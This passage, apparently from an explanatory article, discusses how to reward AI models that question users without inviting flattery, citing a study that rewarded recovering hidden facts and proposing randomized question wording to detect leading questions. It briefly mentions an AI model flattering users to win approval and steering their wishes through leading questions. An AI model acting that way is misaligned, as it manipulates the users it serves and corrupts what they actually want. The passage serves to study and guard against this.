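Developers can also avoid rewarding the questioning model for winning approval. Pranav M R and colleagues rewarded the share of hidden facts recovered, which gives a model no incentive to flatter. But this reward can't discourage leading questions, because the simulated user's wishes stay the same however a question is worded. Detecting whether questions influence wishes requires real people. A developer could randomly vary the order and wording of questions for a small share of users and measure how much their answers change.
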